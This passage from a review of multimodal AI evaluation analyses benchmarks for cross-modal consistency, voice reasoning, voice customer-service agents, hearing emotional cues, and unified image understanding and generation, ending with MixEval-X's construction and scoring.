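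| Pictures → text (V→T) | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| Average | 70.6 | 91.5 |

Modality disparity measures what happens when one medium replaces another and everything else stays the same. To compare pictures with text, it takes the two pairs of arrangements that differ only in that respect and adds up the differences:

disparity = (A→V − A→T) + (V→A − T→A)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the measure is (58.9 − 71.0) + (60.8 − 64.4) = −12.1 − 3.6 = −15.7. Because the measure adds two gaps, replacing text with pictures lowered the model's score by half that on average, or about eight points. The same calculation gives −33.0 for replacing pictures with sound and −48.7 for replacing text with sound.

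Human scores were 9.5 lower when sound replaced text. The sound versions were evidently a little harder for everyone, but that probably accounts for only a small part of Gemini's gap.

Directional imbalance is the difference in score between an arrangement and its reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6 with pictures as the question and text as the options (V→T) and 79.8 with the reverse (T→V), an imbalance of 8.8 points. (The paper's discussion reverses the direction of the drop, but its table shows the higher score with text options.) The imbalance is 6.6 points for sound and text and 1.9 for sound and pictures. Some of the imbalance between pictures and text may have little to do with how well the model connects the two media, because choosing among four pictures requires interpreting four pictures instead of one. People also scored 3.8 points higher with pictures as the question and text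 as the options.

These measures have two weaknesses as tests of consistency. A bark, a photograph and the words "dog barking" refer to the same event, but the words state what the model has to recognize in the recording. A large disparity can therefore come from poor recognition alone. Van Sprang and colleagues ruled this out by checking that each model could read the image. The measures also compare averages, so a model could have no disparity and still answer the same item differently in different formats, as Mistral-Small did with the equations.

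Disparity scores can still reveal a weakness that the average hides. EchoInk-R1, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni with further training, has a slightly higher average than the original, 59.2 percent against 58.6, but its disparity between text and sound grew from −37.4 to −42.7. More input doesn't always help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.2 percent with pictures as the question and text as the options, but 79.8 percent when it also got the matching sound.

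### Where the answers part

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (November 2026), Cho and Park looked for the source of such disagreements inside three open models. They presented XModBench items as recordings or pictures, with the same answer options, and examined the numbers inside each model at the point where it chooses an answer letter.

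A small, three-dimensional part of this internal state was enough to determine which letter the model would choose. A classifier using the rest of the state predicted with 64 to 72 percent accuracy whether the model's answers to the recording and the picture would differ, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two dimensions held most of that signal.

Shifting those two dimensions changed the models' answers no more than shifting two random ones, so developers could not repair the inconsistency by adjusting them. Shifting the part that holds the answer changed 83 to 100 percent of answers at the strongest setting. For items on which the answers had matched, Cho and Park found that applying the shift to only one of the two forms made the answers stop matching in 77 to 100 percent of cases. When they applied it to both forms, this happened in 5 to 25 percent.

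That last result is nearly true by definition, since changing one of two matching answers makes them differ. It shows where a disagreement appears, but not why a recording and a picture lead the model to different answers to begin with. The signal in the two dimensions may also partly reflect how difficult an item is, as the paper acknowledges.

### Mathematics read aloud

The largest reported gap between text and speech comes from VERA, a benchmark that Lin, Hu and colleagues published in September 2025 in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*. They started with about 22,000 questions from five text benchmarks and used language models to discard those that depended on a diagram or were too hard to remember after hearing them. They rewrote the rest for speech, such as by spelling out numbers and symbols, and had software read them aloud. The final set has 2,931 items: 115 problems from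 an American mathematics competition, 161 graduate-level science questions, 1,000 questions about facts, 1,107 that call for web research and 548 about details in a long document, which the models received as text.

The study covered 12 voice systems and several text models. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades in 97.8 percent of a sample of 1,000. Some of the results are shown below, in percent. The average gives each of the five groups equal weight.

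| System | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in text, low effort | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 in text, high effort | 63.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o in text | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-realtime (OpenAI's voice model) | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 between a speech recognizer and a narrator | 59.1 | 27.0 |

Lin and colleagues emphasize the comparison between GPT-5's 74.8 percent and GPT-realtime's 6.1 percent. They call the difference the "voice reasoning gap" and attribute it to a conflict between speaking in real time and reasoning. A text model can try several approaches before it commits to an answer, while a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said. But they also say that they compared very different commercial systems and could not isolate a cause. There are at least three possible causes, and the table gives some idea of their relative importance.

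Speech recognition errors explain little of the gap in mathematics. The last system in the table transcribed the same recordings, and GPT-5 solved most of the problems from the transcripts, so the recordings were clear enough. GPT-realtime may still have recognized the speech less accurately. The paper's word error rates can't settle this because they measure only how clearly the systems spoke.

Most of the gap could come from using a different underlying model. GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, got 12 of the 115 problems (10.4 percent) right in writing, while GPT-realtime got seven right in speech. If GPT-4o is a fair stand-in for the language model inside GPT-realtime, about 64 of the 69 points come from the difference between an older and a newer model, and only about four from the difference between text and speech. That is a big assumption, since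 OpenAI's voice model may be weaker or stronger than GPT-4o in other ways. GPT-4o could also search the web, which GPT-realtime could not. The best control would have been GPT-realtime with typed questions, but Lin and colleagues chose not to use voice models as the text reference because these remain built for speed even when they receive text.

Real-time limits are the hardest cause to assess. GPT-realtime took 2.7 seconds on average to begin answering, while GPT-5 took 4.5 seconds at low effort and 36 at high effort. To see whether more time helps, Lin and colleagues tested Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 with and without its thinking mode. With thinking, the delay rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and the average score fell from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. But the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so this result is weak evidence of what a strong voice model could do with 15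 seconds.

The system built around GPT-5 gives a better estimate of how much a voice interface lowers scores when the reasoning model stays the same. In mathematics, it scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 at low effort but only 4.4 points below GPT-5 at high effort, which oddly did worse than low effort on these problems. Some of the loss came from contradictions introduced by the narrator, a second language model that turned GPT-5's reasoning into speech. On the long documents, where the answer had to exactly match a string of text, the system scored 0.2 percent, while GPT-5 alone scored over 80 percent.

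### Customer service by telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on tasks closer to ordinary use than competition problems are. It turns 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark into phone calls. A language model with a synthetic voice plays the customer, who may want to exchange a jigsaw puzzle or change a flight. The agent has to identify the caller, follow the company's rules and make the right changes in a database. To grade the call, software compares the final database with the correct one, and a language model checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

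These are the shares of tasks completed in text and in calls with clean audio, in percent:

| | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice | Google, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81 | 76 | 71 | 48 | 45 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 | 46 | 28 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 28 | 58 | 20 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 49 | 51 | 31 |

In all three industries, OpenAI's voice model scores five or six points below GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, and both do far worse in telecom than in retail. We would expect this pattern if the voice model reasoned roughly as well as GPT-4.1 but lost a few points because of speech. The pattern fits the VERA results, although here too nobody tested the same model in both text and speech.

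Speech does cause failures of its own. When Ray and colleagues added noise, various accents, interruptions and a poor connection, the averages fell to 35 percent for OpenAI, 38 for xAI and 26 for Google. Accents alone lowered xAI's score on the retail tasks by 18 points and Google's by one, though the accents were synthetic. Two people examined calls for tasks that text models could complete but most voice agents could not, even with clean audio. Of 43 failed calls, they attributed 13 to the agent's logic, 10 to its mishearing and 9 to mistakes by the simulated customer. Agents often got stuck at the first step because they couldn't take down a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out.

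Some of the skills a voice agent needs have no counterpart in a text test. In the realistic calls, xAI's agent talked over the customer in 84 percent of turns, and OpenAI's agent correctly ignored coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people only 6 percent of the time.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *τ-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30 percent for a model from August 2025 to 67 percent about eight months later. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the public leaderboard in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, averaged 81.7 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and 42.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 2. The scores for older models match the original paper's results for realistic audio, so the new scores presumably apply to realistic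 audio too.

The leading score is close to the 85 percent that text models achieved earlier, but a fair comparison would use GPT-6 Astra's own text score, which may be higher. GPT-Live-1 keeps the conversation going while GPT-6 Astra reasons in the background, at medium effort according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The system's 39-point lead over GPT-Realtime 2 is further evidence that much of the old gap came from weaker reasoning, although the speech model changed too.

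The software that connects the two models can matter just as much. *Jarvis* used the same small open speech model and the same background DeepSeek model throughout, and replaced only the program that coordinates them. Completed tasks rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. The gains were much smaller with two other speech models, from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33. A voice score therefore measures the whole system, as do the scores of text agents that depend on their scaffolds.

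### When the voice should change the answer

In all of these tests, the right answer is the same whether the question comes as text, speech or a picture. But a caller's tone of voice or background noise should sometimes change what a system does, and in those cases it is a mistake to respond to the speech just as one would to its transcript.

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, June 2026) tested four commercial voice systems on speech whose words gave no sign of the speaker's emotion. The systems were GPT-Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played three roles. As an emergency dispatcher, it called back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. As a bank officer, it asked a frightened customer to confirm a transfer of $8,400. As a recruiter, it heard a volunteer agree in a mocking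 voice to help.

Each system went through each situation five times, and in 59 of these 60 runs it did what the words suggested. It ended the call, approved the transfer or enrolled the volunteer. In the other run, GPT-Realtime 2 did not approve the transfer.

The researchers also played each system the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems could usually tell. The smaller Qwen model could not, but it acted the same way as the others. Recognizing an emotion is therefore not enough, and three of these systems would have scored well on a benchmark that only tests whether models can name emotions.

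Instructions helped in one situation. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to rely on the words alone if the voice signaled distress or coercion, the systems referred the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 runs. They still ended the call with the crying person in 19 of 20. The study used five runs per condition, one scenario of each kind and synthetic voices, so it shows that these failures happen easily but doesn't show how common they are.

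A larger test from September 2026 is less bleak about the newest models. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, wrote 183 scenarios in which a sound changes the correct action, most of them based on an industry's rules or established practice, and tested 28 systems. To find out whether a system used the sound at all, Mangla compared it with a pipeline that reads only a transcript:

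effect of hearing = (S_audio − S_text) − (C_audio − C_text)

S is the system's score and C is the pipeline's, each measured on recordings and on exact transcripts. If a system scored 50 on recordings and 38 on transcripts, and the pipeline scored 34 and 36, the effect would be 12 − (−2) = 14 points. Subtracting the pipeline's change removes changes caused only by transcription errors. Of the 23 systems that could be tested this way, 11 had an effect reliably above zero, but only one of the seven commercial real-time agents did.

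When the sound was a reason for caution, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the pipeline. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have the power cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the beeping, but three scheduled the disconnection, and none applied the hold that the rules require. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these four systems' scores by 0.04, and perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28.

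Almost all the passes came on scenarios whose instructions stated the relevant rule, so a company may be able to fix part of the problem by writing its rules down. The recordings are a weak point of the study because an AI judge approved most of them without a human check, and that judge agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips both rated. Separate listeners, though, picked the intended cue in 78 percent of their judgments.

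### Choosing a voice product by its text scores

Early in 2026, it would have been a serious mistake for someone choosing a telephone agent to assume that a company's voice product did about as well as its best language model did in text. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 90 percent of the telecom tasks in text, while the company's voice model completed 21 percent in realistic calls. There is no reason to think that the same model did the reasoning in both products. By the end of the year, a voice system could pass reasoning work to GPT-6 Astra, so a team that still relied on the 6.1 percent in mathematics could just as easily make the opposite mistake and rule out speech for any task that requires reasoning.

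A bank that tests a model on typed forms and then uses it on scans may also see accuracy fall, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 95.1 to 94.1 percent when the text was presented as an image, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 fell from 76.5 to 54.5 percent, even though it had read the words correctly.

Text scores can be even more misleading for safety, because a typed test may contain no error. If a caller types that everything is fine, closing the case is often the right decision, and a text benchmark would mark it as correct. The decision becomes dangerous only when the caller says this while crying. Neither better text scores nor more typed questions will reveal this problem. A company can find it by recording the same words in a calm and a frightened voice and checking whether its product responds differently.

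## Models that both interpret and generate images: two sets of scores

A unified model answers questions about images and also generates them. Developers usually test its answers with benchmarks from vision-language research, such as MMMU, and its generated images with measures from image-generation research, such as GenEval or FID. They report the two sets of scores side by side. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (2026), for example, gives separate results for understanding, text-to-image generation and image editing, and *UMM-JEPA* (2026) never averages generation scores with understanding scores.

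Separate scores describe a model well enough, but a team often has to choose one version of it. Suppose training produces two checkpoints, or saved versions:

| | Questions | Generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Checkpoint B | 73 | 77 | 75 |

The averages tie. If the team gives questions a weight of w and generation a weight of 1 − w, A's lead is

(70w + 80(1 − w)) − (73w + 77(1 − w)) = 3 − 6w

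so A wins at any weight below one half and B at any weight above it. A team building software to read forms has a reason to prefer B, but that reason comes from the product and not from the scores.

Rescaling the scores also affects which model wins, though less visibly. Suppose the team sets the worst model in its comparison at 0 and the best at 1 on each test. If question scores run from 60 to 80 and generation scores from 50 to 90, B wins by 0.66 to 0.63. If they run from 40 to 80 and from 70 to 90, A wins by 0.63 to 0.59. Adding one weak model to the comparison could therefore reverse the choice. A plain average makes no sense with FID, where lower is better and there is no upper limit. If the generation score comes from GenEval, errors by its detector could easily account for a three-point lead.

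Two separate scores are enough to choose between models when one is clearly worse. In *UniMore*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the open unified model Bagel to draw details more faithfully and another to describe them better. They then added the changes from both copies to the original model, and had to choose how much of the second copy's changes to include. With 2 percent, the combined model scored 82.0 percent on 500 development questions and 75.0 percent on 100 GenEval prompts. With 20 percent, it scored 82.6 and 64.0. They chose 2 percent because including 20 percent gained only three questions out of 500 and lost 11 points on generation.

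### Whether the two abilities help each other

The choice would be easier if learning to draw also made a model better at interpreting images, since both scores would then rise together. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study that researchers at Meta and Oxford published in August, tests this by training many models on different mixtures of data. These are its main measures:

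- For language, it uses the average score on 11 text benchmarks, and perplexity on held-out text.
- For understanding, it uses the average score on 16 image-question benchmarks, after some further training on instructions. They cover general perception, knowledge, reading text and charts, and spatial tasks such as counting.
- For generation, it uses GenEval, a benchmark with long prompts called DPG-Bench, the similarity between picture and prompt according to CLIP, and diffusion loss. Diffusion loss is the model's error when it removes noise from held-out pictures, so lower is better.

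In the first experiments, the researchers kept one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another. More language data improved both visual understanding and generation. More visual understanding data improved generation but slightly worsened language. More generation data had little effect on language or visual understanding. Because the added data increased the total, these experiments show whether adding each kind of data helps, but not whether it is the best use of a fixed budget.

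The finding that drawing does not help understanding depends on whether one measures immediate accuracy or speed of learning. In a second set of experiments, the researchers used artificial scenes of colored shapes and removed one concept, such as yellow, from the understanding data while leaving it in the generation data. These models did no better on questions about yellow than models that had never encountered it. But when the researchers then trained both kinds of model on scenes with yellow objects, the ones that had already learned to draw yellow learned to answer questions about it much faster. Over 2,000 training steps, their average accuracy was higher by 0.13 to 0.27 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the colors and shapes tested.

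The best mixture of data also depends on the measure. With a fixed budget of one trillion tokens, the researchers compared 21 mixtures, including these:

| Language / understanding / generation, % | Perplexity (lower is better) | Image questions, % | GenEval | Diffusion loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 15.48 | 35.8 | 0.204 | 0.2894 |
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 15.68 | 38.5 | 0.237 | 0.2868 |
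| 50 / 5 / 45 | 16.05 | 35.0 | 0.206 | 0.2785 |

The first mixture has the best perplexity of all 21, the second has the best scores on image questions and GenEval, and the third has the best diffusion loss. A fourth mixture has the best CLIP similarity. The researchers recommend the second mixture, which ties for tenth on diffusion loss. They trained each model only once, and diffusion loss varies erratically between similar mixtures, so small differences in the table mean little.

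The same disagreement appeared when the researchers trained much larger models, with 13.5 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. The recommended mixture used a fifth as much generation data as a 50/25/25 mixture, and it raised the average on image questions from 41.4 to 43.1 percent and GenEval from 0.467 to 0.482. But diffusion loss worsened from 0.261 to 0.272, the highest of the four large models, and FID slightly, from 5.13 to 5.23. GenEval and DPG-Bench check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, a skill a model can partly learn from language and understanding data. Diffusion loss and FID compare the model's output with real pictures. The study is therefore good evidence that a model needs little generation data to follow prompts, but weaker evidence that it needs little to make realistic pictures. The researchers suggest more generation training at a later stage.

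They also conclude that models should learn from text and images together from the start. A large model that got no images for the first 60 percent of its training did worse on image questions and diffusion loss than one that got them throughout. But its GenEval score was slightly higher (0.471 compared with 0.467), so a team that looked only at GenEval would have seen no reason to include images from the start.

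*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of training a model on both understanding and generation also depends on the model's design. When the model used the same parameters for everything, joint training produced almost the same GenEval 2 score as training on generation alone (51.0 compared with 51.2), but a lower score from HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer (5.92 compared with 7.05). With separate parameters for all visual data, joint training improved generation but worsened understanding. Using separate parameters only for the images being generated avoided both losses.

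Wu and colleagues also found that learning to draw and edit geometric diagrams raised a model's score on a geometry test from 59.9 to 65.4 percent. Learning to describe the same diagrams in words instead raised it to 63.6 percent, so about two thirds of the gain may have come from the extra examples rather than from drawing.

### Checking answers and drawings against the same facts

Even when both scores rise, a model may be able to recognize something but not draw it, or the reverse. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites evidence of "modal aphasia", in which a model reproduces a picture accurately but can't reliably recall its content in words. Separate benchmarks can't detect this mismatch because they test different items.

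In April 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues) introduced the benchmark XTC-Bench, which tests image interpretation and generation on the same facts. XModBench compares a model's answers across media, but doesn't compare those answers with the images it generates. Wang and colleagues used software to turn each of 2,000 photographs into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The graphs contain more than 31,000 facts, such as "the bench is green". The software uses each graph to write one prompt that covers the whole scene, along with questions that each test a single fact.

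The model answers the questions about the original photograph and, separately, draws a picture from the prompt. The software extracts a scene graph from the drawing, and a judge model marks each fact in the answers and in the drawing. If u is the mark for the answer and g the mark for the drawing, both from 0 to 1, then for each fact

agreement = 1 − |g − u|

weighted agreement = (1 − |g − u|) × (g + u) / 2

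A model that correctly calls the bench green but draws it red gets 0 on both measures. If both responses are wrong, it gets 1 for agreement and 0 for weighted agreement. The marks depend only on how correct each response is, so a model that calls the bench blue and draws it red gets 1 for agreement, even though its answer contradicts its drawing.

These are the results for six of the nine models with agreement scores:

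| Model | Drawing | Answering | Agreement | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.623 |
| Bagel | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.569 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.499 | 0.681 | 0.573 | 0.390 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.499 | 0.659 | 0.585 | 0.377 |
| Show-o2 | 0.465 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.333 |
| MMaDA | 0.265 | 0.380 | 0.630 | 0.144 |

MMaDA has the third-highest agreement because it is very often wrong in both tasks, so agreement alone is a bad basis for choosing a model. Weighted agreement is much better. It had a 0.86 correlation with people's ratings of whether the answers and drawings were correct, compared with 0.39 for plain agreement.

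Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency is an independent dimension of performance, which neither the drawing score nor the answering score reliably predicts. But the plain average of those two scores ranks all nine models in the same order as weighted agreement. For ranking these models, the benchmark's main benefit seems to be that it measures both abilities on the same facts and scale, which makes an average less arbitrary.

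Weighted agreement could still distinguish two checkpoints with the same average. If every mark is either 0 or 1, weighted agreement is the share of facts that a model gets right in both tasks. If both tasks had tested A and B on the same facts, that share could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent for A and from 50 to 73 percent for B. A team that needs a model to draw a scene and then discuss it would have good reason to prefer the checkpoint with the higher share.

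### Tasks that need both abilities

A model can be right about the same facts in both tasks and still be unable to use one ability to support the other. Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *Unison*, test this with 2,169 items in four groups:

- The model answers questions about a picture and draws its own version from the caption. A judge model answers the same questions about the drawing, and the model gets credit only if the two answers match and are correct.
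- The model gets a picture and a complicated editing instruction. It marks the area to change and then makes the edit.
- The model draws something to help it answer a question. For example, it draws the cube that a flat pattern would fold into, and then names the color of the top face.
- The model looks for mismatches between a picture and its instruction or caption and tries to correct them, for up to five rounds.

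The overall score is the average of the four group scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71.3 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 69.8, Bagel 53.2 and OmniGen2 51.3. Liu and colleagues trained their own judge model on 8,000 labeled examples, and it matched human ratings about as well as Gemini 3 Pro did.

The last three groups average an understanding score with a generation score, which can again hide a model's weakness in one of them. In the group on finding and correcting mismatches, Bagel scored 7.2 for understanding and 57.7 for generation, while another open model, UniWorld, scored 46.4 and 16.2. Their combined scores are nearly equal, at 32.5 and 31.3, even though the models have opposite weaknesses.

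The results for drawing as an aid to answering are also hard to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25 percent. Bagel answered 28.2 percent correctly and no other open model did better, while GPT-5.2 got 44.8 percent. Liu and colleagues treat a combined score above the average of the understanding and generation scores as a sign that drawing helped, but they define the combined score as that average, so it can never be higher.

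Bai and colleagues reported that their changes to Bagel raised its average on Unison from 55.3 to 60.4, but this large gain is little evidence of cooperation between interpreting and generating images. The whole gain came from the group on correcting mismatches, where the number of replies without a readable list of mismatches fell from 234 to 25 out of 264. Across the other three groups, the average fell slightly, from 61.9 to 61.4.

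*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, with 1,000 questions that require both text and pictures in the reply. For example, a good answer to why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty needs a picture of the inside of the crown as well as an explanation. Each question has its own rubric, for a total of 10,417 criteria. A language model drafted the rubrics and people revised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the replies, and the score is the share of criteria that a reply meets. On a sample of replies, Gemini's grades matched people's on about 90 percent of the criteria.

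The leading models on UEval closely resemble checkpoints A and B in the example. GPT-5-Thinking scored 49.1 for pictures and 83.8 for text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4 and 75.5, but their averages are nearly equal, at 66.4 and 66.0. With other judge models, GPT-5-Thinking's average for the same replies ranges from about 57 to 73, a far larger difference than the 0.4 points between the two models.

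When half of a total score comes from text, the total can also rise while the pictures get worse. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised Bagel's UEval score from 30.9 to 31.4 but lowered its score on WISE, which tests whether generated pictures reflect knowledge of the world, from 39.9 to 22.7. A team that relied on UEval alone could have kept the fine-tuned version.

### Describing a picture and redrawing it

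*A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores models without using a judge model. For example, an existing benchmark might show a photograph of a shop and ask what its sign says. The model first describes the photograph in words, then draws a new picture from the description alone, and finally answers the question from that picture. Each step runs in a fresh session, so the model cannot see the original photograph after the first step. The score is the share of correct answers, and the protocol needs no new questions or labels.

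These are the average scores on four benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Original picture | Model's own drawing |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 70.2 | 53.4 |
| Bagel | 74.3 | 53.0 |
| Ovis-U1 | 73.1 | 48.7 |
| Show-o2 | 63.3 | 46.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 58.8 | 44.4 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 73.9 | 44.1 |

UniWorld ranks second on the original pictures and last on its own drawings, so its question score alone is a poor measure of how well it handles the whole process. But Zhang and colleagues report that an average of separate measures (accuracy on the original pictures and two CLIP similarity scores) ranks the models in broadly the same order as the combined test, so the combined test again adds less to the ranking than its design might suggest.

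It also doesn't show which ability to improve. On a benchmark about text in images, OmniGen2 answered 79.4 percent of questions correctly from the original pictures, 60.1 percent from its descriptions alone and 56.6 percent from its drawings, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the description. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced single steps with outside models on a smaller sample of the same benchmark, the results pointed to the drawing. A different image generator raised OmniGen2's score by 12.1 points, while a different describer lowered it by 1.5.

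The main comparison has no blind baseline either. On MMBench, one of the four benchmarks, Bagel scored 76.4 percent from its own drawings, but some of its correct answers may not have depended on them.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Four open models took all three tests, and the tests rank them differently:

| Model | Weighted agreement (XTC-Bench) | Consistency task (Unison), % | Own drawings (Zhang and colleagues), % |
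|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 0.569 | 80.3 | 53.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.377 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.390 | 69.8 | 44.4 |
| Show-o2 | 0.333 | 72.5 | 46.6 |

Bagel is far ahead of OmniGen2 in the first column and slightly behind in the last. Janus-Pro comes second in the first column and last in the other two. One likely reason is that the questions differ in difficulty. In Unison's consistency task, all four models answered at least 92 percent of the questions about the given pictures correctly, so the order depended on the images they generated, and Janus-Pro's were the worst. XTC-Bench has harder questions, many of them about how objects relate to each other, and Janus-Pro answered those better than OmniGen2 or Show-o2.

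Each test also depends on assumptions that could favor one model over another, and a team that adopts its score accepts a weighting that is easy to overlook. XTC-Bench relies on software to read scene graphs correctly, even from strange drawings, and counts facts about the main subject and the background equally. Unison relies on its judge model and gives four very different tasks equal weight. Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that a description of at most 256 tokens can cover everything the questions ask about, so it penalizes a model for details that are hard to put into words. It also gives no credit for beauty or realism, so a crude sketch with the right facts would score as well as a convincing photograph.

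So far there is no evidence that any of these tests leads to better training choices. Wang and colleagues propose no training method, Liu and colleagues recommend training for consistency as future work, and Zhang and colleagues leave using their score in training for later. Bai and colleagues made their choice with MMBench and GenEval and reported Unison only for the finished model. *UniPath* (2026) likewise checks a finished model with a related test, which measures how much information survives when a model describes a picture and redraws it. The score rose only from 0.835 to 0.838.

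*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) comes closer, because it uses a model's own understanding as a reward when training it to generate images. But this is a training method and doesn't show that a combined benchmark picks better checkpoints. A team could test that by saving a dozen checkpoints from one training run, choosing one by the usual pair of scores and another by a combined test, and asking users to compare the two blind on their own work.

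## MixEval-X: one benchmark for eight combinations of input and output

If one benchmark covered every medium to the same standard, a team building a model for several media would not have to choose among incompatible tests. *MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt at such a benchmark. It covers eight combinations of input and output, from questions about images to plans of action. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025.

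Ni and colleagues argue that researchers in different media developed their evaluations in isolation. Language researchers had hundreds of multi-task tests, while audio researchers still relied heavily on task-specific benchmarks. They write that this produces inconsistent signals, "misleading and bottlenecking the overall progress of various modalities".

The paper documents the unevenness but does not measure whether it slowed progress. Ni and colleagues found 17 suitable question-answering benchmarks for images, 14 for video and only 3 for audio. They tested 37 models on image questions and 9 on audio questions. The lack of good tests may have held audio models back, but researchers would also have had little reason to write tests when there were few models to evaluate. The paper does not try to separate these explanations, and it gives no example of a developer misled by a poor benchmark.

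### From web questions to test items

Ni and colleagues wanted a test that resembles what people really ask, so they began with Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They prompted an open language model, Vicuna 33B, to find questions and requests in it, and had GPT-4 check about 20,000 of the results. Then they trained Vicuna on the corrected examples. In tests, the trained model missed fewer than 1 percent of real queries, and more than 98 percent of the passages it selected were real queries. It found two million queries, which GPT-4 Turbo filtered and sorted by medium.

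The understanding tests use the web questions only to select items from existing benchmarks. Software converts the text of every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning. For each web question, it picks the benchmark question with the most similar embedding, along with that question's picture, video or recording and its known answer. If several web questions match the same item, the item counts several times, because removing the duplicates would make common requests look rarer than they are.

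Ni and colleagues then dropped items on which most models gave the same answer but it didn't match the answer key. This removes errors in the key, but it could also remove good questions on which most models make the same mistake. Each understanding test also has a harder version with half as many items.

There was no such stock of general questions with answers for generation and action, so a language model rewrites web text into new tasks and then checks them for errors. It is instructed to be specific even when the original text is not. In the examples included in its instructions, "Eligible artwork. The artwork MUST be of wildlife." becomes a request for a forest at sunrise with deer, birds and rabbits, and "How about an egg feast?" becomes an order to put a heated egg in the sink. More of the content in tasks like these comes from the language model than from the web page, which weakens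 the claim that they represent real use.

Every generation task has a second step in which the model has to make a change. In one task, for example, it has to create a banner of the Sydney Opera House with the city's logo and then remove the logo. In the action tasks, the model gets a goal, a list of permitted actions and the steps taken so far, and it has to list the remaining steps, which are not carried out.

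| Input and output | Items | Where the items come from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 2,000 | 17 benchmarks | Percent correct |
| Video to text | 2,000 | 14 benchmarks | Percent correct |
| Audio to text | 1,000 | 3 benchmarks | Percent correct |
| Text to action | 100 | Rewritten web text | Judge model's rating |
| Image to action | 100 | Rewritten web text | Judge model's rating |
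| Text to image | 200 | Rewritten web text | Elo from crowd votes |
| Text to video | 200 | Rewritten web text | Elo from crowd votes |
| Text to audio | 200 | Rewritten web text | Elo from crowd votes |

### The old differences return

The eight tests draw their questions from a common source but have no common score. On the understanding tests, a judge model compares each answer with the known one, without access to the picture or recording. It can give partial credit in tenths. In one worked example, "troublesome road" earns 0.6 because the correct name is "troublesome valley road". This method improves on the brittle grading code of MMMU and ScienceQA, both of which supplied questions. But the judge's instructions still differ between media. On multiple-choice questions about videos, the judge must pick the closest option if the answer matches none of them, while the instructions for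 images don't cover that case.

Judge models also rate the action plans. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 10, but the judge's instructions use 1 to 10, which gives even a useless plan a tenth of the marks. The instructions also describe the reference plan as human-written, but according to the paper, language models drafted these plans and human review was optional.

The audio questions are the weakest of the understanding tests. With only three benchmarks to draw on, even the closest match will often be a poor one. The leaders are also hard to separate. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio-7B beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on the hard version by 24.6 percent to 24.0, a difference of three questions in 500. Broader audio suites such as AHELM came later, and a new version of MixEval-X could draw on them.

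For a summary chart, Ni and colleagues put each company's flagship models on a scale from 0 to 100 for all eight combinations, using win rates in place of Elo scores. A win rate depends on the opponents, so a company with 60 for image questions and 60 for image generation is not necessarily equally good at both.

### What an Elo lead means

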